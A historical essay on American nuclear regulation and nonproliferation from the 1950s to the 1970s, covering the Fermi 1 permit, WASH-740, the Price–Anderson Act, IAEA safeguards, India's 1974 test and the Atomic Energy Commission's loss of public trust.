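Price's staff went through the committee's objections one by one. The company had promised more experiments, the Commission was expanding its own breeder research, and the reactor could not run without a second licence. At the start of August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," said Commissioner Harold Vance, who thought that waiting for firm assurance might delay an important programme. The commissioners added the word "conditional" to the permit and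 issued it on 4 August, four days before the ceremony. Murray asked them to say publicly that the vote had been split, and they refused.

The Commission took at least some account of its safety advisers. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues a week later that he did not think the Commission had gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to the research they wanted. The engineering decision was defensible, but the secrecy is much harder to defend because it kept the people of Detroit and Toledo from learning about doubts that the applicant had read in June.

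### The unions' lawsuit and the melted fuel

Three trade unions with many members in the area asked the Commission to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They were probably motivated by both politics and safety. Democrats had just lost the vote on government reactors, and a union official argued in a memo that the time was "ripe to expose" the permit. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, insisted publicly that he cared about safety and not about who owned the plant.

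The Commission granted the hearing but let construction continue. It reaffirmed the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959. The unions went to court, and in June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for them two to one. The majority held that the Commission had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation, and that it needed compelling reasons to allow this one so close to large cities.

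The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two, on 12 June 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had set up a step-by-step process. At the first step, the Commission needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of the general type could run safely at the site, but could leave the definitive finding until the company applied to operate it. The Court would not assume that the Commission would neglect its duty later because a company had spent money in the meantime.

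In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court ruling, Justice William Douglas called this a "light-hearted approach" to the most dangerous process people had ever conceived. He argued that once a company had invested millions, the momentum was on its side, and that no agency wanted to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He returned to the point in 1974, in the Court's *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, quoting an article that described the conversion of construction permits into operating licences as "automatic". That record suggests that the construction permit settled whether a plant would run, leaving the operating licence to settle only how. But it only partly supports Douglas, because the Commission could still demand expensive changes before it let a reactor start, and a company that expected such demands might correct its own design.

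Fermi 1 started up in August 1963. On 5 October 1966 its operators were slowly raising the power when radiation alarms sounded, and they shut the reactor down. Some of the fuel in two assemblies had melted. After a long search, investigators found that a loose piece of zirconium had blocked the flow of sodium. The piece came from plates at the bottom of the vessel that the builders had added late in the project to help spread out molten fuel if the core melted.

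No dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped and nobody was hurt. The containment and the shutdown worked, as the Commission had said they would. Brooks was also right, because a trivial detail caused the accident, and none of the experiments the company had promised in 1956 would have found it. The company repaired the reactor and restarted it in 1970, but it never ran well, and in 1972 the Commission declined to extend its licence.

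### WASH-740

Neither reactor builders nor insurers could say what a severe accident would cost. In May 1956 Libby gave Congress estimates, which the Commission revised in June. If a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity released all its radioactive material, the property damage might total $180 million to $900 million.

The Commission then had Brookhaven National Laboratory do a fuller study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, published in March 1957 and usually known by its report number, WASH-740. The study assumed a reactor producing 500,000 kilowatts of heat, enough to generate well under 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, about 30 miles from a city of a million people. The reactor had run for 180 days, so its fuel held a large stock of radioactive material. The study estimated the consequences of three accidents under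 different weather conditions. In the mildest, the containment held; in the second, only the more volatile materials escaped; and in the worst, half of all the radioactive material escaped into the air.

The highest estimates were 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Radiation could kill people up to 15 miles away and injure them up to 45 miles away. The lowest estimates were no deaths outside the plant and about half a million dollars of damage.

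The top figure was almost eight times the Commission's highest estimate of nine months earlier, although the imagined reactor was smaller and released only half of its material. The estimates evidently depended heavily on assumptions about the wind, the rain and how much contaminated land people would have to leave, and the scientists chose pessimistic ones for the worst case. They also asked experts how likely a major release was. With so little operating experience to draw on, the experts made educated guesses, which ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion a year for each large reactor.

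### The Price–Anderson Act

During the hearings on the 1954 act, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, had warned that damage from an accident could exceed the assets of any company or insurer involved. Insurers responded by forming pools that could offer about $60 million of cover for each reactor. They had never before offered any industry more than $15 million.

The Atomic Industrial Forum wanted more and paid for a legal study at Columbia University. The study's preliminary report came out in March 1956, a week before the Joint Committee held a private seminar on insurance, and the Forum sent copies to the participants. The report argued that the government should help and that the public needed protection as much as the companies did. Mazuzan and Walker judge it influential. The Forum's role in this law is much easier to trace than the influence of Eisenhower's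 speech on the 1954 act, because the report reached the legislators just before they agreed that the government should be involved.

Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in August 1957. The law required the owner of a large reactor to buy the private insurance available, and the government would pay for damage above that amount, up to another $500 million. It also capped the total liability of everyone involved, including the reactor's designers and suppliers. If claims exceeded the cap, a court would divide the money among the victims, and Congress could vote more.

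James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested the $500 million figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars, not because anyone had calculated it. Anderson liked it because he thought Congress would refuse to sign a "blank check".

| Layer or estimate | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Private insurance | 60 |
| Government indemnity | 500 |
| Total liability cap | 560 |
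| Commission's 1956 estimate, full release from a 200,000-kilowatt plant | 180–900 |
| WASH-740 worst case, property damage only | 7,000 |

In the worst case, the cap would have covered 8 per cent of the property damage. A family that lost a house worth 10,000 dollars would have received 800 dollars, if no money went to the injured or the relatives of the dead. Congress knew this when it voted, because WASH-740 had come out five months earlier.

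Supporters still had a serious case. Unlimited liability is worth little to victims if the liable company is bankrupt, and few utilities could have paid even 560 million dollars. The act gave victims a fund that would not otherwise have existed. McCune told the Joint Committee in 1957 that without such a law General Electric would stop work on a large reactor it was building near Chicago. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and some companies had been content to wait while insurers worked on the problem. But Consolidated Edison, which said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not delay its plant near New York, announced a year later that it would not load the fuel until the insurance problem was solved.

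In 1956, Chet Holifield, a Democrat on the Joint Committee, dissented from the first version of the bill. He wanted the government to build reactors at isolated sites. He saw the insurers' caution as a warning and thought the bill would encourage companies to risk other people's lives. The Bureau of the Budget had argued that free protection would be a subsidy, so the act charged each licensee $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity.

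By a rough calculation, the subsidy lay in the damage above the cap. The operator of the reactor in WASH-740 would have paid a fee of 15,000 dollars a year. On the experts' most pessimistic odds, one worst-case accident in 100,000 years, the government's 500 million dollars would cost an average of 5,000 dollars a year, which the fee would have covered. The 6.44 billion dollars of property damage above the cap would average 64,400 dollars a year, and no one charged the operator for that. On the most optimistic odds, that damage would average about 6 dollars a year. Smaller accidents would add to both sums. Whether the subsidy was large or trivial therefore depended on a probability that nobody knew.

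The usual defence of the act is a better argument for government funding than for the cap. The Commission's first proposal, in 1956, had no upper limit, so the Treasury would have protected the companies and paid the victims in full. The Commission's staff warned that any fixed figure would be arbitrary and might not cover the public's losses. Congress added the limit mainly to reassure members who worried about the budget, which left people living near the reactors to bear any losses above it.

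Anderson also used the bill to respond to the Fermi 1 affair. His amendments gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a permanent place in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The Commission disliked all three changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. The first legal reaction against the Commission's secrecy came from legislators who were as eager for nuclear power as the Commission was. Anderson's staff had also considered assigning promotion and regulation to separate agencies, but advised against it for the time being because too few qualified people were available to staff a new regulator. Congress did not split the Commission until 1974.

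By 1962 six sizeable power reactors were running in the United States, two of them built without government subsidy, and eight more were under construction. None could yet compete with coal on cost. The Commission told President Kennedy that nuclear plants might make up as much as half of the country's generating capacity by 2000, which turned out to be far too high. Even so, within eight years of the 1954 act private companies were running reactors, which no American company had previously been allowed to own, and no member of the public had died in an accident at one of them. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) presents the act's single federal regulator as a model for AI, but in these years that regulator was also the industry's chief promoter.

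## Reactor exports, the IAEA and the spread of weapons, 1953–1978

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way to nuclear exports and to private reactors at home. Under Section 123 of the act, the United States can help another country develop nuclear energy only under an agreement that requires specified safeguards (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). Safeguards are inspections and accounting meant to show that nobody has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the central exchange of Atoms for Peace abroad, the supplier provided technology, fuel and training, and the recipient promised to use them peacefully.

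The United States signed agreements with more than twenty countries in 1955, starting with Turkey. Most covered small research reactors, which train scientists and make medical isotopes but generate no electricity. The United States normally leased each country up to six kilograms of uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, diluted with enough ordinary uranium to make it useless for a bomb. It also offered to pay half the cost of a reactor, up to $350,000. American officials had thought much less about plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs, than about the enriched uranium they supplied.

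These agreements differed from the international pool of material that Eisenhower had proposed in 1953. He thought it an advantage that the pool could start without "a completely acceptable system of worldwide inspection and control". The Soviets were unenthusiastic, and the Americans saw little point in drawing down only their own stockpile. According to *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich 2018), which draws partly on newly opened archives, State Department officials later concluded that the White House had announced the plan without considering the risks of spreading nuclear materials and technology.

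### Geneva, August 1955

Delegates from 73 countries attended the United Nations conference where the Americans showed off their small reactor. Its president, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within twenty years. Governments released much secret research, and French chemists described how to extract plutonium from used fuel. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the conference helped India obtain American, Canadian and British assistance.

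In the days after the conference, scientists and officials from the United States, the Soviet Union and four other countries met privately in Geneva to discuss how to stop countries from diverting fuel. The American delegation, led by the physicist Isidor Rabi, suggested adding strongly radioactive tracers to the fuel so that instruments could follow it. It had drafted this scheme at short notice in a hotel room. The Soviets had come unprepared, and the two sides did not agree on a method. But Roehrlich notes that experts from different countries were discussing inspection and auditing together for the first time.

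Rabi came away worried and told Gerard Smith of the State Department that controls had to be working before American reactors were built abroad. He said that "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had some plutonium. At about the same time, Smith reported that Atoms for Peace would give a number of countries nuclear skills earlier than they otherwise would have had them, and that the United States had not considered who would control the plutonium from power reactors abroad. Five months later, the United States supplied heavy water for a reactor in India that was very well suited to making plutonium.

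### An agency with two duties

Twelve governments drafted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Washington between February and April 1956. They met without the press, and the Soviet delegate suggested voting on the text as a whole so that disagreements over individual articles would not spoil the appearance of unanimity. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957. People who want an international body to oversee AI often cite it as a model.

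The IAEA's statute required it both to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody used its assistance for a military purpose. The agency's duty of control concerned weapons, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to regulate reactors, and it left reactor safety largely to its members.

The IAEA's duty to apply safeguards covered only its own assistance and whatever else governments asked it to supervise. The Soviet and Indian delegations had also separated membership from safeguards, so a country could join and vote without ever receiving an inspector. The statute did not deal with weapons programmes that a country kept entirely secret.

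American policy had changed greatly in ten years. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch had presented an American plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. He did not believe that safeguards alone could stop a nation determined to get the bomb. The Soviets proposed to leave plants under national control and inspect them periodically. Western governments called this inadequate because inspectors would miss hidden plants, but they later adopted a similar system. Allan McKnight, the IAEA's first inspector general, thought that the priorities had been reversed, with the promotion of peaceful uses now coming first and "control as an adjunct".

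Few IAEA members were eager for inspections. Many developing countries saw them as a new kind of colonialism, industrial countries feared that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets, and the western Europeans wanted to inspect themselves. Even inside the IAEA, the technical assistance offices regarded safeguards as a nuisance.

### How safeguards grew

Safeguards work like an audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. It should have 110 left. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and find 109. The missing kilogram may be a weighing error or residue in the pipes, or somebody may have taken it. The IAEA later settled on 8 kilograms as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb, so one missing kilogram would not cause much alarm. But at a plant that handled several tonnes, a bomb's worth could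 go missing within the ordinary margin of measurement error.

The IAEA's inspection system grew slowly. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022) notes that the agency did not hire its first inspector until two years after its founding.

| Year | Step | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | First model agreement | Research reactors, power reactors under 100 megawatts, and material that states volunteered |
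| 1962 | First inspection | One research reactor in Norway |
| 1965 | Second model agreement | Large reactors as well |
| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | All nuclear material in peaceful use in member states without nuclear weapons |
| 1971 | Model agreement for the treaty | Detailed rules for those inspections |

Fear of nuclear weapons spreading did more than the promotion of nuclear power to speed up international controls. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964, both superpowers wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, and the Soviets were especially anxious about West Germany. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalled that his country became "more Catholic than the Pope" about safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection, and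 kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty did not require the five countries that already had nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

An IAEA committee spent nine months in 1970 and 1971 working out what the inspectors could do. Any member could attend, and India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa all took part, although none had joined the treaty. South Africa wanted to confine inspectors to the material that a government had declared. Most delegations rejected this, and a Hungarian delegate objected that each state would then decide what the agency could see. But the delegations agreed that the agency should ask for only "the minimum amount of information and data" it needed, much as Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission to impose only the minimum of regulation. They dropped the definition of "verification" from the glossary because they could not agree on one. Countries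 that sold uranium won an exemption for raw material.

Roehrlich shows that the drafters were modest about what inspections could do. Inspectors could discover that a government had taken material but could not stop it, and the drafters hoped that the risk of early discovery would be a deterrent. The committee gave the agency a right to special inspections when something looked wrong, but the agency hardly ever used it. The political scientist George Quester warned in 1970 that regulators tend to become too friendly with the industries they watch, but the IAEA did not begin rotating its inspectors until the 1980s.

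### CIRUS and the test of 1974

Canada agreed in 1955 to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor, and in February 1956 the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it. The reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, U.S. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India could therefore mine and make its own fuel instead of depending on the few countries that could enrich uranium. A reactor of this kind is also very well suited to producing plutonium for weapons.

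In its agreement with Canada, India agreed to use the reactor and anything it produced for "peaceful purposes only". The American contract for the heavy water limited it to research into and use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes. Neither document defined "peaceful" or provided for inspectors, and the IAEA did not yet exist. CIRUS started up in 1960. Four years later India opened a plant nearby to extract plutonium from the used fuel, using the kind of chemistry that scientists had described at Geneva.

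On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Indira Gandhi's government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had broken no promise. This argument was more plausible then than it sounds today. The United States had spent years studying how to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, and countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty could expect to share in the benefits of such explosions. But the United States in 1970 and Canada in 1971 had told India that, in their view, their agreements with it did not allow them. The same device could dig a harbour or destroy a city, so the distinction between a peaceful explosive and a weapon depended entirely on India's stated intention.

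The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had already addressed this problem by barring members without nuclear weapons from making nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever the purpose, but India refused to sign. Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days of India's 1974 test. The United States reacted mildly at first and accepted India's assurance that the American heavy water was no longer in the reactor. Only in 1976 did it concede that some of it probably had been.

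Rabi had been right about India, but that does not prove that Atoms for Peace caused India's test. Bhabha had started building a nuclear programme in the 1940s, and India fought a war with China in 1962, two years before the Chinese test. India would probably have built a plutonium-producing reactor eventually, but Canada and the United States gave it a better one sooner, without requiring inspections.

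### Rules for exporters

In 1975 the main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to promise explicitly not to make any nuclear explosive and to accept safeguards on what they bought. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. Like the French railway rules after the Meudon crash, the new conditions closely matched the failures that had prompted them.

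India's test was only one reason for them. French and German companies were also offering to sell these sensitive plants, and their governments disliked losing orders to stricter competitors. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists proposed sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which the United States stopped, reduced or placed under tighter safeguards. A committee of exporters under the Swiss official Claude Zangger had also been drawing up a list of sensitive goods since 1971. France, a major seller, had stayed out of both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Zangger's committee, but India's test helped bring it into the talks.

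Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A country that wanted American nuclear exports now had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself or bought elsewhere. The suppliers' group did not adopt the same condition until 1992, and until then a country that disliked the American terms could look for another seller. India did so when the new law threatened the supply of American fuel to its power station at Tarapur, and France took over in 1982.

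### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a threat to their security. He statistically analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000, and also studied India and Pakistan in detail. Even help that seems innocent, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk, because a government with trained people and working reactors can build a bomb more cheaply and so needs less provocation to try.

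However, a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian nuclear agreements, so the help it receives may be as much a sign of its ambitions as a cause of them. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to the article. In his own research, Matthew Kroenig emphasizes a smaller group of transfers, namely enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and bomb designs. On that view, suppliers could safely go on selling ordinary reactors if they kept the sensitive technology to themselves, as the exporters of the 1970s were trying to do.

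Miller made the fullest case against the idea that nuclear energy leads to weapons. He looked at reactors that generate electricity rather than at agreements, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a plant. He measured how often weapons programmes began, counting each country in each year between 1954 and 2000 as one observation. The numbers of programmes below are calculated from his percentages.

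| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to begin a weapons programme, but countries with a reactor either working or under construction were more than twice as likely. Richer, industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds for the broader group were 40 per cent higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. By a rough calculation from the rates in the table, that would raise the risk of starting a programme over 25 years from about 5 per cent to about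 7 per cent. Industrial capacity alone multiplied the odds by about seven.

Four programmes are very few to draw conclusions from, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power. If Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, is excluded, even the unadjusted difference is no longer close to statistical significance. His figures for success also rest on few cases. Of the nine countries that pursued the bomb while they had a nuclear energy programme, four got it, compared with three of the eight that had none.

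Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also attract spies and inspectors, and that a country that buys its fuel abroad has more to lose from sanctions. Secret programmes avoid both problems. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. It thought that one would depend on Iraq buying a large reactor, preferably one for electricity, but Iraq was soon enriching uranium in secret.

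The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Miller deliberately left out research reactors such as CIRUS, so his results can't show that the kind of export that helped India was safe. Most of his reactor years also fall after 1970, when inspection had become much stricter. He attributes the weak link between nuclear energy and weapons largely to policies that governments adopted because they feared the link was strong. Fuhrmann's finding is a better guide to the first fifteen years of Atoms for Peace, when suppliers gave away a lot with few checks, while Miller's better fits the sale of an ordinary power station to a country that accepts inspectors and imports its fuel.

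### Whether promotion paid for inspection

In *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), Roehrlich argues that the IAEA's two duties, promoting nuclear technology and inspecting its use, depended on each other. Governments joined because they wanted the technology, and their membership extended the reach of inspections. By offering technology and keeping inspection fairly gentle, she argues, the agency also made non-proliferation "more than the interest of a superpower 'cartel'". Davenport describes the offer of technology as a necessary trade-off for control over its use. Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable Review 15-24*, largely accept the argument and mostly criticize the book for what it leaves out, notably the nuclear industry and the other international bodies in the field.

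The failure of the Baruch Plan partly supports Roehrlich. The plan put control first, whereas the IAEA began by promising isotopes and reactors and attracted members from both sides of the Cold War. But the plan failed mainly because the Soviets were building their own bomb and did not trust an authority that the Americans might dominate, and more generous technical aid would hardly have changed that. Promotion explains why so many countries joined the agency better than it explains why inspection became strict. Inspection became strict in the 1960s because the two superpowers feared China, West Germany and each other.

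Suppliers could also have been more careful at first under the same bargain. Canada and the United States could have insisted on inspecting CIRUS themselves in 1956, as Rabi's advice implied, though India might then have gone to another supplier or waited until it could build a reactor alone. By 1965, when the IAEA was ready to inspect large reactors, India had a working reactor, a plant to extract the plutonium and no obligation to admit inspectors.

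President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By the end of 1978, six had tested them, and Israel almost certainly had them too. The number stayed lower partly because of alliances and American pressure, and partly because many governments never wanted the bomb. Miller counts 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors between 1945 and 2009 and did not pursue nuclear weapons, including Japan, Sweden and both Germanys.

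## How American nuclear regulators lost public trust, 1962–1979

While American reactors were spreading abroad, the Atomic Energy Commission lost much of its authority at home. It had begun the 1960s with few opponents. In a 1960 telephone survey, 64 per cent of Americans responded favourably to the statement that "atomic power should be used to produce electricity", and only 6 per cent unfavourably. Within fifteen years Congress had abolished the Commission and given its safety work to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The fullest account of how this began is J. Samuel Walker's history *Containing the Atom* (1992), which shares its title with Jasanoff and Kim's article. Walker wrote it as the NRC's historian, with full access to the old Commission's files, and he often criticises the Commission.

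### A reactor for Queens

In December 1962 the utility Consolidated Edison applied to build a large reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, New York. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, became the plan's best-known critic. He had argued in a lecture at Princeton that the Commission overstated the country's need for nuclear power and understated how much its hazards set it apart from other fuels. In April 1963 he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he "would not dream of living in the Borough of Queens" beside such a plant. One senator called him unfair, and Congressman Chet Holifield suggested that oil interests had influenced him. In *Change, Hope and the Bomb*, Lilienthal (1963) went further, proposing that other government bodies and private companies take over most of the Commission's work.

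Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who then chaired the Commission, answered in November that he would happily live "next door to the atom". But by September his own safety staff had already hinted to Consolidated Edison that the Ravenswood site would probably be unacceptable, because nobody could guarantee that the containment would hold all the radioactive material after a severe accident. The company withdrew in January 1964, citing cheap hydroelectric power from Canada.

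The regulators had therefore done their job, and for much the same reason Lilienthal gave. They did it privately while their chairman was reassuring the public, so residents had no reason to credit them with stopping the plant. The staff kept blocking reactors in city centres for years, but the commissioners never made the ban official policy.

### The study that stayed unpublished

The Price–Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability for accidents, was due to expire in 1967. Holifield asked whether the Commission's 1957 accident study, WASH-740, was still valid. In July 1964 Brookhaven National Laboratory agreed to update it, and some officials hoped that seven years of experience would lead to less severe estimates.

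The figures were worse, mainly because utilities were now planning much larger reactors. Kenneth Downes, who led the Brookhaven team, was told to estimate the worst imaginable accident, so he assumed that the emergency equipment failed and the containment broke open. He told officials that radioactive material could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. One estimate was 45,000 deaths, though the team soon decided to leave casualties out. Another was $17 billion in damage.

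Officials then looked to probability for reassurance. A consulting firm found that reactors of various types had run for 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a catastrophe. From this record, the firm could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 a year for each reactor. If the true chance were one in 500, a record that long without a catastrophe would still occur about one time in twenty. The consultants believed the real risk was much lower, but they did not have enough data to show it.

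The Commission needed an alarming estimate to justify extending the Price–Anderson Act and a reassuring one to justify putting reactors near cities. Commissioner John Palfrey wanted to publish the study. He told his colleagues that they were calling the risk small enough "to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to bear. Meanwhile, Clifford Beck, the safety official in charge, showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, whose chairman recommended sending Congress a brief statement instead.

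In June 1965 Seaborg told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but he gave no figures. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of the journal *Nucleonics* not to report on the study. David Pesonen, who had led a successful campaign against a reactor beside the San Andreas fault at Bodega Bay in California, asked for a copy of the study. Palfrey, who had by then given in to his colleagues, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen accused the Commission of suppression in *The Nation* that October. The Commission released the working papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

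Walker thinks the decision was probably inevitable, and both unfortunate and inept. Too many people knew about the study for it to stay secret. He also points out that engineers lost little, since the update did not greatly advance the method. The Commission did more lasting harm by consulting the industry about a public danger and misleading a citizen who asked about it.

### Warm rivers and cancer estimates

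Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and opposition spread as the number of building sites grew. The Commission and the industry mostly treated public doubt as ignorance that better information would cure. They produced films and booklets, and the Commission renamed the "maximum credible accident" the "design basis accident". The president of the American Nuclear Society proposed a friendly symbol called Able Atom, which he thought would improve on the radiation warning sign.

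One early dispute was over waste heat. Power stations cool their steam with river or lake water and return it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can harm fish. Nuclear plants warmed the water more than coal plants because they used heat less efficiently. The Commission said that the law allowed it to regulate only radiation, and a federal appeals court agreed in January 1969. The Commission also opposed bills to widen its powers unless they covered coal plants too. That demand was fair, but it alienated potential allies. Many conservationists had welcomed reactors as a way to reduce coal smoke, and they now saw an agency protecting its industry from added costs. Utilities largely ended the dispute by building cooling towers.

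The argument over radiation did more damage because it began in a laboratory the Commission funded. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at Livermore in California, calculated in 1969 that if everyone in the country received the permitted average dose of 0.17 rem a year, there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases annually. They later raised the figure to 32,000, and Gofman called the limits "legalized murder".

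The Commission replied that the whole population could never receive such a dose. According to the NRC's short history by Walker and Wellock, most plants in 1968 released less than 3 per cent of what the rules allowed in water and less than 1 per cent of what they allowed in air. The Commission also objected that the two men had estimated the effects of small doses from the known effects of large ones. Most radiation specialists sided with the Commission.

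Both sides had a point, because Gofman and Tamplin were attacking the limit while the Commission was defending the plants. Their first figure was defensible. Radiation protection bodies today assume a cancer risk of roughly 5 per cent per sievert (100 rem), which implies about 17,000 cancers if 200 million people receive 0.17 rem each. The same bodies warn, however, against adding up tiny doses in this way. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the deaths from such exposure at between 3,000 and 15,000 a year and judged the limit unnecessarily high. By then the Commission had proposed to cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. It could have done so years earlier at little cost, since the plants were already far below the old limit, and it got little credit for acting under attack.

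### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The Commission read this narrowly. It would rely on other agencies' assessments, its licensing boards would discuss environmental effects only if somebody raised them, and it would not start these reviews until March 1971. Its staff were already overwhelmed, because their caseload had grown by about 600 per cent in five years while their numbers had grown by about 50 per cent.

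Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay sued. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court held that the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the act. The Commission had to rewrite its rules and assess each plant's environmental effects itself. In practice this stopped licensing for a time, causing a longer delay than the one the Commission's policy was meant to avoid.

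Seaborg had announced his resignation two days earlier. His successor, the economist James Schlesinger, declined to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting in Florida not to expect the Commission to fight the industry's political and commercial battles, and said the Commission's job was to act as "a referee serving the public interest". Some environmentalists were pleased. But Schlesinger had also inherited a dispute over whether the reactors' main emergency system would work.

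### Would the emergency water reach the core?

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms stay radioactive and keep heating the fuel. A reactor supplying 1,000 megawatts of electricity still produces roughly 200 megawatts of heat just after shutdown and about 40 an hour later. Water normally carries this heat away. The water is very hot and under great pressure, so if a large pipe breaks, most of it turns to steam and escapes in well under a minute. The fuel's zirconium tubes then heat up, and above about 1,200 degrees Celsius they react quickly with the steam, grow brittle and give off more heat. The emergency core cooling system is meant to pump in fresh water before that happens.

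For years the Commission had relied on the containment building to hold in radioactive material even if the cooling failed. A task force reported in 1967 that this was no longer certain, because in large reactors melted fuel might burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor. Engineers nicknamed this possibility the China syndrome. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at anything like full size. The Commission had been moving money from research on that system to its breeder reactor.

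In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam blocked the emergency water, so none of it reached the core and about 90 per cent ran out through the break that had drained the vessel. The test showed that engineers could not rely on their calculations to predict what the water would do, though it did not show that real systems would fail, because the model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its pipes were arranged differently.

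Commission officials tried to keep the results quiet and did not even tell the Joint Committee. In June 1971, before their own task force had finished its work, they published interim rules that in effect limited how hot reactors could run. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in Massachusetts two years earlier, called the rules vague and meaningless. The Commission hoped to settle the matter in a single national hearing, so that opponents could not raise it against every new plant.

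The Atomic Energy Commission's hearing on emergency reactor cooling began in early 1972, lasted a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The most damaging witnesses were the Commission's own experts. Two of its reactor specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised before the interim rules appeared that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to license plants that relied on it. Scientists from the Commission's laboratories at Oak Ridge and in Idaho also voiced doubts. Critics could now quote these experts instead of asking the public to trust outsiders over them.

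The final rule, issued at the end of 1973, lowered the permitted peak temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. In tests that began in late 1978 on a small working reactor in Idaho, the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The Commission's engineers had been broadly right about the hardware, but they had asked for trust before they had the evidence to support their position, and had concealed evidence against it.

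### Why Congress split the Commission

Critics had long compared the Commission's dual mandate to a fox guarding a henhouse. That complaint alone had not persuaded Congress to split the agency, and industry's wish for quicker decisions did at least as much to bring about the split. After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, Nixon wanted an agency that would license reactors faster by concentrating on that task. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 gave research, development and weapons to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and left the NRC with only regulation. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both vote for it, much as both sides in the debate over the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 had accepted that law.

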